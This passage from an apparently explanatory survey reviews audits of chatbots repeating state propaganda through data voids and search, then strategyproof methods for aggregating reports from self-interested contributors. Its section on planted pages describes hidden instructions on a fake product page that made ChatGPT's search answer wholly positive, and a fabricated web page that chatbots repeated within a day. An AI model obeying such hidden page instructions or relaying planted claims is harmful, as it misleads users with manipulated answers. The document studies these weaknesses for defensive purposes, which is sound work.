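Alyukov and colleagues explain this by *data voids*, topics that reputable sources have barely covered. A chatbot can find thousands of good pages on the status of Crimea, but it may find only the site that published the story when asked about a named official's supposed confession about a secret laboratory. They argue that the problem is a shortage of good information rather than manipulation, because successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of questions.

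This is fairly strong evidence against the network having changed the models' general beliefs through training, but weaker evidence against manipulation through search. A planted page is most likely to be retrieved when it has little competition, as in the experiments where a few planted texts were all that a model retrieved. The table would therefore look much the same if an operator were trying to reach chatbots through search. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they think Pravda would then concentrate on obscure topics, whereas it republishes pro-Kremlin material of every kind. However, a site that republishes so widely will fill many voids even if nobody targets them, and whether anyone planned it matters little to a user who gets a wrong answer.

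The explanation also suggests that reliable publishers could help by covering the neglected topics, and search engines could help by warning chatbots when a query has few good results. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary. They ran it on one day, in English, and did not test other explanations directly.

Some failures come from apparently good sources rather than from a shortage of them. In June 2025 a false story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux said that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the story after British and Australian news outlets had carried it. NewsGuard itself rated one of those outlets 100 out of 100 for reliability. Weighting sources by reputation would have made this failure worse.

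### Other audits, other questions

In June 2024, Sadeghi (2024) reported on a NewsGuard audit that tested ten chatbots using stories from fake local news sites created by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes a study of chatbots' answers to neutral, biased and openly manipulative questions about Ukraine and NATO. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) presents NewsGuard's comparison of ten Western chatbots with seven Chinese ones on false pro-China claims.

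Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises the largest of these audits, a study from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Jan Fillies and two co-authors asked four AI applications 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election, in three languages, over ten weeks. The questions covered subjects such as how the election worked, who the candidates were and minority rights, and did not start from false claims.

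| Audit | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi, 2024 | Repeating a false story, with or without a disclaimer | 32% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Same answers | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Study described by The Insider | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| Lin and Blachez, 2026, Western chatbots | Failing to debunk a false claim | 24% |
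| Latvian election study, 2026, questions in Russian | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% |

These figures are not comparable enough to rank or to read as a trend. The highest, 34.6%, covers only citations, some of which may have been harmless. Someone who asks about Moscow's position on minority rights in Latvia might reasonably want a link to the Russian government. The rate also depends heavily on the definition, and falls to 17.8% if only sources that a hostile state directly owns are counted.

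Language made more difference than anything else in the Latvian study. The 34.6% for questions in Russian compares with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. The simplest explanation is that a question in Russian leads chatbots to pages in Russian, many of which the Russian state controls or influences. This requires no campaign aimed at chatbots, but it still gives Russian speakers in Latvia different evidence about the same election. The study's 18,263 answers came from only 54 questions, each asked about 28 times per application and language, so the figures are precise for those questions but might be quite different for another 54. NewsGuard similarly found that chatbots were more likely in Mandarin than in English to repeat false claims spread by Chinese state media.

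Wording had a smaller but consistent effect. In the study that The Insider describes, chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for manipulative ones. Critics object that loaded questions provoke the errors they measure. NewsGuard replies that people do ask such questions, sometimes to confirm what they already believe and sometimes to produce propaganda. That is a fair reason to include them, but an average over the three styles reflects real use only if each style is weighted by how common it is, which outsiders don't know. The topic mattered at least as much. Chatbots cited these sources in 28.5% of answers to questions about Ukrainian conscription and views of NATO, and in at most 10% for questions about war crimes or refugees.

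Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that researchers had found chatbots citing an outlet under EU sanctions. Sanctions on an outlet evidently don't keep its material away from chatbots. But this evidence, too, is about what chatbots cite, and it doesn't establish how often they accept the claims in what they read.

### When declining to answer counts as failure

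Comparing NewsGuard's audits of August 2024 and August 2025 can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how one treats refusals. The Decoder reports the rates of false answers and refusals for ten leading chatbots, and the last row of the table is calculated from those rates.

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
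| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

The share of false answers almost doubled over the year, but NewsGuard's broader fail rate, which also counts refusals, fell from 49% to 35%. During that year the chatbots gained live web search and stopped refusing to answer. Among the questions they did answer, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, though the questions they newly answered were probably the harder ones.

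Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of the pro-China claims, against 24% for Western ones. Refusals also account for most of this gap, because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Counting refusals as failures makes sense here, since Beijing, like the tanker owner, may be satisfied with a refusal, but refusals don't show that the models had absorbed false claims.

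The reported rate also depends on whether answers with disclaimers count. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* breaks down the one third in NewsGuard's 2024 audit. Of 570 answers, 152 simply repeated a false story and 29 repeated one with a disclaimer. Without those 29, the rate is 27%.

Results also depend on the kind of product. In an August 2026 test by NewsGuard and the US public broadcaster NPR, chatbots rejected about three quarters of the false claims, and the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. These summaries may matter more than the chatbots because people see them without having decided to consult an AI system. Riddle also cites one poll in which 72% of respondents said they use Google's summaries.

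### Mistral and the Estonian benchmark

The French company Mistral has had more of these tests than most, and the results vary widely. NewsGuard put its failure rate at 37% in both 2024 and 2025. According to Euronews (2025), the newspaper *Les Echos* found that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. In April 2026 NewsGuard found a higher rate in French (56.6%) than in English (50%).

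Some of the variation in failure rates may be due to chance. The Mandarin audit used ten claims in three styles, or 30 questions per language. Mistral's rate of 36.67% matches 11 failures out of 30, and 17 out of 30 would be 56.67%. With 30 questions, a chatbot that fails half the time could easily have a measured failure rate anywhere from 32% to 68%.

Mistral attributed the *Les Echos* results to differences between versions of its assistant with and without web search. NewsGuard thinks the Pravda network is probably responsible for the pro-Russian answers. A test without web search can help separate the two routes, and the Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, released one in 2026.

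The institute asked 60 models 75 questions in English, Estonian and Russian. It had worked with Propastop, a volunteer group that tracks propaganda, to identify 14 Russian narratives, including ones about the status of Crimea and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Some questions were neutral, some contained false assumptions and some were meant to elicit misinformation. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each answer from 1 to 5, and Propastop's experts validated the grading.

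Claude models took the top places, and the best scored 95.2. Mistral came 47th (Trabucchi, *European AI and the propaganda test*), and the institute judged all four Mistral models likely to use Russian propaganda (Desmarais, 2026, *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda spread by Europe’s flagship AI*). Web search therefore can't be the whole explanation for Mistral's results, but the benchmark doesn't show that Pravda contributed to them either. A model might have learned the same narratives from decades of Russian state media, or might too readily accept a question's assumptions.

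The grader came from the same company as the winners, and AI graders may prefer answers that resemble their own. The check against human experts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. According to the Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, the institute publishes its data and methods, so others can investigate. The same page lists six benchmarks, only one of which measures propaganda resistance. A model's "overall" score is the average of whichever benchmarks it has taken, most of them about Estonian language and knowledge.

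Estonia also has a stake in the subject. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) says the benchmark aims to measure whether models avoid taking positions on topics that Russia "uses in its strategic narratives". A model that accepted every falsehood from another government could still get full marks. The scores therefore measure resistance to one interested party rather than general accuracy, though this doesn't make them wrong.

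### Planted pages and product recommendations

Companies can use the same methods as states, and they benefit more directly because a recommendation may lead to a sale. In December 2024 *The Guardian* gave ChatGPT's search tool a fake product page for a camera. With an ordinary page, the answer was positive but balanced. When the page contained hidden instructions to be favourable, the answer was entirely positive, even if the page also carried bad reviews. Because the newspaper supplied the page's address, the test did not show whether the tool would have found the page on its own.

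The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested both steps in February 2026. He published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products repeated the claim, though Claude did not. Google said it knew people were trying to game its systems and was working on the problem. Nobody else had written about the subject, which made it a data void, whereas a false ranking of running shoes would have to compete with hundreds of real reviews.

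In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed that carefully written web pages could make the AI search tools of Bing and Perplexity promote one product and discredit its rivals. They also found that each seller has a reason to write such pages whatever the others do, and that the answers get worse for everybody when all sellers do it.

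Estimates of how well generative engine optimisation works have fallen. The 2023 paper that introduced the term reported that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. But *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto and colleagues, 2025) found most such techniques largely ineffective and sometimes harmful to the page that used them. Moving a page higher in the list that the model reads worked much better, and the gains shrank as more competitors adopted the same techniques. This somewhat supports defences that rely on search rankings, since marketers apparently still need to get their pages ranked highly by the search engine first.

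### The missing comparison

Measuring a campaign's effect requires knowing how the chatbot would have answered without it. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 false answers to 100 questions about claims spread by the Pravda network. Without the network, it might still have given 18, because it could have found the same claims on the Russian sites that Pravda copies from. The network would then be responsible for only two of the false answers, but an audit would show the same 20% failure rate as if it had caused all 20. The network may have the most effect in languages where its own translation is the only version of a story, but none of these audits tests that.

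A company that runs a chatbot could fairly easily test how the network's sites affect answers based on web search, by blocking the sites and asking the same questions again. Outsiders can't do this with a public product. Testing the effect of the articles in training data would require a second model trained without them, and researchers have done this only with small models or small additions to the training text.

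Audits also miss problems their designers didn't think to test for. Most start from false claims that fact-checkers have already found, so they overlook campaigns that nobody has noticed. An answer that contains only true statements will generally pass, even if an interested source chose those facts and kept others offline. Once an audit draws attention to a claim, reporters can publish corrections and developers can adjust their models, so chatbots may improve on the claims that auditors test without becoming harder to mislead about others.

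## Methods that treat contributors as strategic

Blocking one propaganda network doesn't change what its operators want, and they can start another. Most defences try to detect false reports or limit their effect. Some economists and computer scientists have instead looked for rules under which a false report gains its author nothing or leaves the author worse off. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes the usual model, in which a contributor weighs the value of a favourable decision against the cost of changing its data. Most of this work assumes that the contributor knows the rule and picks the most profitable report.

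### Limiting the damage and removing the gain

A robust rule limits how far a false report can move the result, whatever the contributor's motive. A strategyproof rule leaves contributors no reason to send a false report, but it may not limit the damage if someone sends one anyway. Suppose a rule picks one of ten contributors at random and adopts its figure. A contributor that wants the result near its own value gains nothing by reporting a different one, since its report matters only when the rule picks it. But if a saboteur reports an absurd figure, the rule will adopt it one time in ten. Libor's trimmed mean excluded absurd figures, but contributors could still gain from small lies.

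The median does well on both counts. Suppose five contributors have true values of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to its own value. The table shows what the contributor whose true value is 7 can achieve if the others report honestly.

| It reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (the truth) | 5.6 | 5 |
| 14 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 204.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4 |

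With the mean, this contributor can get exactly the result it wants by reporting 14. With the median, no false report brings the result closer to 7 than a truthful one does. Coordinating with the contributor at 10 doesn't help either. To raise the median, someone at 5 or below would have to report a higher figure, which would move the result further from that contributor's own value. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to Moulin (1980).

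The guarantee depends on how the median is defined for an even number of reports. With two contributors at 0 and 1, the usual median is the midpoint, 0.5, and the contributor at 0 can bring it down to 0 by reporting −1. Moulin's remedy is to add a fixed, invented report to make the total odd. The guarantee also assumes one report per contributor. If the contributor at 7 submits two more reports under other names, the median of the seven reports is 7.

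### A contributor that wants the highest possible figure

Suppose the five values are measurements of pollution from a factory, and the contributor that measured 2 is suing the factory. It wants the result to be as high as possible, whatever it measured. If it reports 1,000, the median rises from 5 to 7. If the contributor that measured 4 also reports 1,000, the median rises to 10. The median is no longer strategyproof, but the result still can't exceed the highest honest measurement as long as most reports are honest. A contributor that measured 7 or 10 also gains nothing by exaggerating, since its report is already above the median.

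A rule of this kind can restore the full guarantee only by ignoring this contributor. Suppose honesty were always its best policy, whatever the others report. If it had measured 2, reporting 2 would have to give at least as high a result as reporting 7. If it had measured 7, the reverse would have to be true. The two reports must therefore give the same result. This holds for any pair of reports, so the contributor's report cannot affect the result. To use its evidence, an operator needs something else, such as a payment, a check or an opponent with the same information.

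Strategyproof estimation is therefore most useful when contributors want different results, but each wants an accurate answer about its own case. A Zara manager who wants the forecast to match demand at their own store fits this description. A manager competing for scarce stock probably doesn't, because a higher forecast is always better for their store.

### Several numbers at once

Most models contain many numbers. The geometric median extends the median to this case by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. In effect, every contributor pulls the result towards its report with the same force, however far away the report is. A contributor to a single number can only pull up or down, so exaggerating adds nothing, but with two or more numbers it can also change the direction of its pull, and so may gain by misreporting.

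El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three contributors in which the geometric median ends up about 15% further from an honest contributor's target than if that contributor had lied. They also prove that the ratio of these two distances has no upper limit in general, so the geometric median is not even approximately strategyproof. It is still robust, since no minority of contributors can move it arbitrarily far. The worst cases are rather unlikely, because the other reports must fall almost on a line and the contributor's target must be in a very precise place.

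The result is more encouraging for large groups. If the other reports come independently from one smooth distribution, the possible gain from lying almost certainly stays below a limit. This limit depends on the distribution's shape and is low when the total distance to the reports rises about equally fast in every direction from the median. If the curvature of that total distance is 10% greater in the steepest direction than in the shallowest, honest reporting leaves the median at most about 10% further from a contributor's target than lying would.

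The limit is much higher when opinion is polarised on one question and fairly uniform on the others. Contributors then gain by shifting the emphasis of their reports towards the polarised question, which makes opinion look more polarised and increases the incentive to do it again. Giving contributors less influence on that question can reduce the problem, but it is not yet known how to calculate the right adjustment.

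Taking a separate median for each number is strategyproof for single contributors but not for groups. It can also produce an impossible combination of numbers. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero, so none of the budget is spent. The geometric median would give each project a third.

### How much accuracy honesty costs

Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as demand at a shop, from features like the shop's size and location. In the strategyproof version, the features are public, but only the contributor knows its true value, and it wants the prediction for itself to be close to that value. Under ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, contributors can gain by exaggerating, as they can with the mean. Minimising the sum of absolute errors instead removes that incentive but may increase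 the squared error.

The median can produce about twice the total squared error of the mean. If 51 contributors have a value of 0 and 50 have a value of 1, the mean is about 0.5 and the squared errors from it add up to about 25. The median is 0, and the squared errors from it add up to 50.

For regression in general, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) left a wide gap between the best known guarantee and the proven limit. With *n* contributors, the best known rule could have up to *n* times the minimum squared error, but the worst-case loss known to be unavoidable was only a factor of two. Huang, Pan and colleagues closed the gap in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (September 2026). Their rule minimises absolute errors, with more weight on contributors whose features give the model more room to change their predictions. In the worst case, its squared error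 is *d* + 1 times the minimum, where *d* is the number of coefficients, and they prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less.

A model with ten coefficients could therefore have up to 11 times the minimum squared error, which means a typical error about 3.3 times as large. This is a large increase, but the limit no longer grows with the number of contributors. With 1,000 contributors, the old guarantee allowed a factor of 1,000.

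Adding randomness can keep contributors honest with less loss of accuracy. To estimate a single number, the rule can return the mean half of the time and a randomly chosen report the other half. Suppose one of five contributors exaggerates by 10. This moves the mean by 2, and the rule returns the mean half of the time, so the contributor's expected gain is at most 1. There is also a 10% chance that the rule returns the contributor's own report, which is now 10 away from the truth, so the expected loss is 1. On average, the contributor can't benefit from exaggerating. The expected squared error is at most 1.5 times the minimum, compared with 2 times without randomness. For ten coefficients, the best such rule has a factor of 1.83 instead of 11.

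This works only if contributors mind an error in proportion to its size. If they mind the square of the error, they gain from a small exaggeration. For a contributor whose value is 4 above the mean, exaggerating by 1 narrows the gap to 3.8. That reduces the squared error by 1.56, or 0.78 after allowing for the 50% chance that the rule uses the mean. The contributor expects to lose only 0.1 from the chance that its own report is picked. Huang and colleagues prove that no randomised rule can improve on *d* + 1 for such contributors. The randomised rule is also far less robust than a median, since it sometimes adopts a single contributor's figure.

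Some evidence suggests that real people respond to these incentives. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study in which participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof method.

### Classifiers for people who withhold data

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, most American colleges required applicants to submit an SAT or ACT score. Some applicants took both tests and sent only the better result, and the college couldn't distinguish them from applicants who had taken only one. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) design classifiers for this problem, assuming that applicants can hide a score but can't forge one.

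Hiding information must never help an applicant. If the classifier accepts an applicant with certain scores missing, it must also accept anyone who could look the same by hiding scores. Suppose 100 applicants have only an ACT score, which is high, and 60 of them are qualified. Another 80 have a high ACT score and a low SAT score, and 10 of them are qualified.

| Policy | Errors if nobody hides a score | Errors if applicants hide scores |
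|---|---|---|
| Accept only the first group | 50 | 110 |
| Accept both groups | 110 | 110 |
| Reject both groups | 70 | 70 |

The first policy looks best on past data, but if the college adopts it, the second group hides its SAT scores and the college accepts everybody. The best policy that satisfies the condition is to reject both groups. This is hard on the 60 qualified applicants who took only the ACT, but accepting them would also mean accepting 70 unqualified people from the other group.

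Krishnaswamy and colleagues offer three methods. MINCUT considers every combination of features in the training data and finds the assignment of "accept" and "reject" that satisfies the condition with the fewest errors. It is optimal when the true distribution is known, but when there are many features, the data contains too few examples of each combination. HILL-CLIMBING trains several classifiers, each of which needs a particular set of features, and accepts an applicant if any of them does. Reporting more features can only add classifiers that might accept the applicant. IC-LR is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and accepts an applicant whose total is above a threshold. It allows no negative weights or values and counts a missing feature as zero, so hiding a feature can never raise the total. For a feature that hurts an application, such as debt, the method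 can include a reversed version that is higher when debt is lower.

They tested the methods on four sets of credit applications, from which they had randomly removed 20% of the values to represent data missing for innocent reasons. Half of the applicants in each set deserved credit, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy when the methods used all features, with numerical values sorted into categories. The standard method fills each gap with a typical value and then applies logistic regression.

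| Data | Standard, nothing hidden | Standard, strategic hiding | IC-LR | HILL-CLIMBING, best four features | MINCUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 53.4% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% | 69.4% | 49.9% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% | 64.9% | 55.0% |

When applicants strategically hid information, the standard method did no better than guessing on two of the four datasets. IC-LR was at most three percentage points less accurate than the standard method on honest data, and its accuracy stays the same when applicants are strategic. MINCUT was little better than guessing in these tests, but it did about as well as the others with only four features. The applicants' strategies were simulated. The methods also need training data from which nobody has strategically hidden anything, which is a serious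 limitation for a company's own safety records or a web corpus.

A ship-rating system could apply the same condition by never giving a ship with a missing log a better score than the complete log would have earned. This would remove the reward for switching off a transmitter but would also penalise honest ships in areas of poor reception.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) finds that a decision-maker who keeps the classifier secret can make many times more mistakes in the worst case than one who publishes it. In the paper's model, people who can't see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of past ones. The additional mistakes arise partly because the decision-maker can no longer predict how people will respond.

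### Paying for agreement

An operator can pay contributors for accuracy if the truth eventually becomes known. Peer prediction is for cases where it never does, and pays a contributor according to how its report compares with another's. *Infochain* (Goel, van Schreven and colleagues, 2019) uses it to collect facts that trigger automatic contracts, such as whether a web service was slow enough for its clients to get compensation.

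The Peer Truth Serum is a payment rule that pays more for agreement on an unusual answer. If a randomly chosen peer gives the same answer, the contributor receives 1/*R* − 1, where *R* is the share of the other contributors' answers that match it. If the peer disagrees, the contributor pays 1. Suppose 20% of answers are "bad service", and when one honest client has seen bad service, another has too 70% of the time. If the peer is honest, a client who truthfully reports bad service then earns 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 on average.

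| The client saw | Average payment for "bad" | Average payment for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad service | 2.50 | −0.63 |
| Good service | −0.63 | 0.16 |

A client earns the most by being honest in both cases, and honesty earns 0.63 on average. A lazy client who always answers "good" earns nothing on average. Contributors leave a refundable deposit so that the system can collect negative payments.

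The calculation assumes that the peer is honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) is one of several works to note that honesty is only one of many equilibria in the original method of Miller and colleagues (2005), and that uninformative ones can pay at least as well. Clients could agree to answer "bad" for every service whose name begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. If that covered half of the services, they would always match and earn 1 each time, more than honest clients do. In the tanker example, the owner, charterer, buyer and terminal would all say no and collect payments for agreeing, while the harbour worker would pay a penalty for telling the truth.

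Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that the usual guarantees of honesty assume contributors value each extra unit of payment equally. Someone who only wants to reach a bonus threshold may do better by lying. They offer a stronger guarantee for yes-or-no questions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, and proves that honesty is close to an equilibrium in sufficiently large groups.

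In sensor networks, a source can also manipulate what other participants observe. Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025) study a device whose distance from each observer is measured by how quickly it replies (*Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*). The device can delay its replies to seem further away, but it cannot make itself seem closer.

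Suppose observers stand at 0 and 10 km along a road and the device is at 4 km, so the true distances are 4 and 6 km. To pretend to be at 7 km, the device would have to show distances of 7 and 3 km, but it can't reduce the second from 6 to 3. If it is at 12 km, beyond both observers, it can pretend to be at 15 km by adding 3 km to both distances. Milionis and colleagues prove that payments can make honesty a strict equilibrium only if observers surround every place where the device might be. If there is also some chance that one observer is unconditionally honest, perhaps because the network's owner runs it, honesty is the only equilibrium. Even so, they find that in general no payment scheme resists collusion, including by one party that acts as both device and observer under different names.

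### When the stake is larger than the payment

According to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), even models that consider how a forecast will be used assume that the experts gain nothing from its use beyond their payment. Wüthrich, York and Parkes drop this assumption in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023). In one of their examples, a city asks experts how likely a severe storm is before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company benefits from a higher answer.

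Suppose the city will spend $10 million on construction multiplied by the probability that a single expert reports. The expert secretly receives 1% of the spending, so each extra percentage point is worth $1,000 to them. To encourage honesty, the city also pays the expert *B* × (1 − (outcome − report)²), where the outcome is 1 if the storm comes and 0 if it doesn't. The expert would maximize their expected earnings from this payment alone by reporting their true belief, but the secret share raises their best report by $100,000/(2*B*).

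| Maximum payment for accuracy (*B*) | Best exaggeration |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | The expert reports 100% |
| $1 million | 5 percentage points |
| $10 million | 0.5 percentage points |

Even a payment as large as the whole barrier budget leaves a small distortion. A slight exaggeration costs the expert almost nothing in accuracy payments, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain from construction grows in proportion to it. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out manipulation if the decision depends at all on the reports. The distortion grows at least in proportion to the experts' total stake divided by the budget. Consulting more experts reduces the distortion if the total stake and the budget stay the same.

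Bribes are easier to guard against than experts' personal stakes. In the model, a company that bribes an expert offers a share of the whole investment, including the part the city would have made anyway. If the experts are paid enough for accuracy, buying even a small distortion would cost the company more than it would gain, so it offers no bribe. The budget for these payments is finite but grows with the company's potential gain.

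Goel and colleagues also calculate that payments can normally be a small fraction of what a contributor would gain outside the scheme by lying. This is plausible for a crowd in which one answer rarely changes the result. But a tanker's owner is one of very few informed parties, so its answer could easily decide the result. There may also never be a known outcome to score that answer against.

### Audits and fines

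By auditing contributors, an operator can threaten them with a loss much larger than any payment it could afford to offer. Suppose a tanker owner earns an extra $2 million by hiding a sanctioned loading behind a false position. An inspector checks a random 10% of broadcasts against satellite images, and an owner who is caught forfeits the $2 million and pays a $20 million fine. On average, lying earns the owner $1.8 million (90% of $2 million) and costs $2 million in fines (10% of $20 million), for a net loss of $200,000.

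Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, state the general condition for deterring a lie. The chance of detection, multiplied by the difference in value between getting away with the lie and being caught, must be at least what the lie gains over the best honest alternative. In their example, an applicant can earn a credential for 0.6 or fake a statement of assets for 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1. With a 5% chance of detection, the total for faking is 0.2 + (0.05 × 2) = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, the total is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The threshold is 20%. A system that only chooses how to weight evidence would have to discount or ignore statements of assets, but one that checks 20% of them can use them.

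The fine has to be collectable. If the tanker belongs to a company with only $5 million to lose, the inspector would have to check 29% of broadcasts to deter the same lie. That is difficult when satellites pass over most coastal waters only about once every six days. An inspector can improve the odds of catching a lie by concentrating checks on suspicious reports. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) analyses a policy that always checks reports that must be false and spreads the rest of a fixed budget evenly over the suspicious ones.

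Audits also accuse honest people. Radar misses up to 5% of large ships. At that rate, checking 10% of 1,000 honest broadcasts would wrongly accuse about five owners and cost them $100 million in total. Checking 29% with the $5 million fine would accuse about 14 or 15, but cost them about $73 million. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an operator who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers heavy penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks. They also find that checking more than is needed to deter lies makes things worse, because it adds false accusations without preventing any more lies. An inspector would presumably want a second image before imposing a fine of this size.

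### Payments between participants in training

When several organisations train a model together, one of them can exaggerate its updates to pull the model towards its own data. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, calculate the effect when participants jointly estimate an average. If one of ten participants triples its updates, the final estimate ends up about 17% closer to that participant's own figure and less accurate for the group.

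Chen and Wang propose a payment after every round between each pair of participants that exchange models. Both use the versions they have already exchanged to calculate how abruptly each other's model changed course. The participant whose model changed more abruptly pays the other in proportion to the difference. This requires no central server. Chen and Wang prove that, if the others are honest, the total a participant can gain by manipulating its updates stays finite however long training lasts. The model also converges to the correct answer. An honest participant with unusual data may have to pay at first, but its expected payments shrink to zero over time.

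The size of the payments depends on the fastest rate at which any participant's reward can change with the model. The designer must therefore know an upper limit on what participants have at stake, and a participant with a larger hidden interest could still find manipulation worthwhile. Chen and Wang also exclude malicious participants, who want to disrupt training regardless of their own losses. Such a participant might even earn money by sending very small updates.

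### What each kind of defence covers

The table compares these methods with robust aggregation, filters that keep one report from each chain of copies, and weighting by provenance.

| Defence | What it assumes | Fabrication | Alteration | Repetition under several names | Withholding | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | An honest majority with similar information | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Only with verified identities | Partly, if most sources disclose fully | Yes, below the tolerated share |
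| Filtering | False or copied reports are recognisable | If they stand out | Poorly | Most copies, fewer rewrites | No | No |
| Provenance weighting | Origin or past record predicts honesty on this question | Partly | If readers can check signed originals | If the common origin is known | Only with a list of expected items | No, if the colluders look independent |
| Strategyproof rules | Each contributor wants a result near its own true value | Removes the gain | Removes the gain | No | Only rules designed for it | Some rules, such as the one-dimensional median |
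| Peer prediction | Honest peers with related information, and a small outside stake | Yes | Yes | No | Not directly | No |
| Audits and fines | Checkable facts and collectable fines larger than the gain | Yes | Yes | If auditors can trace who is behind each name | If auditors know what should exist | Yes, if the check is independent |

Audits have the widest coverage, but they only work for facts that leave a trace someone can inspect. They could deter a contributor from reporting a false ship position much more easily than from making a slanted but defensible Libor submission. Most of the entries for withholding depend on knowing what information the contributor had.

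Combining defences can remove a guarantee one of them had alone. A weighted median remains strategyproof if its weights don't depend on the reports. Truth discovery calculates its weights from the reports, so a contributor can answer one question dishonestly to gain influence over another, even if the last step is a weighted median. An operator could avoid this by basing the weights on something the reports don't affect, such as verified ownership.

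Testing can't fully replace a proof that a rule rewards honesty. Some developers train a neural network to act as the rule and penalise it whenever a search finds a profitable lie. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the search may miss the best lie, so a rule that seems to reward honesty during training can fail when someone searches harder. A contributor with millions of dollars at stake has good reason to search harder than the developer.
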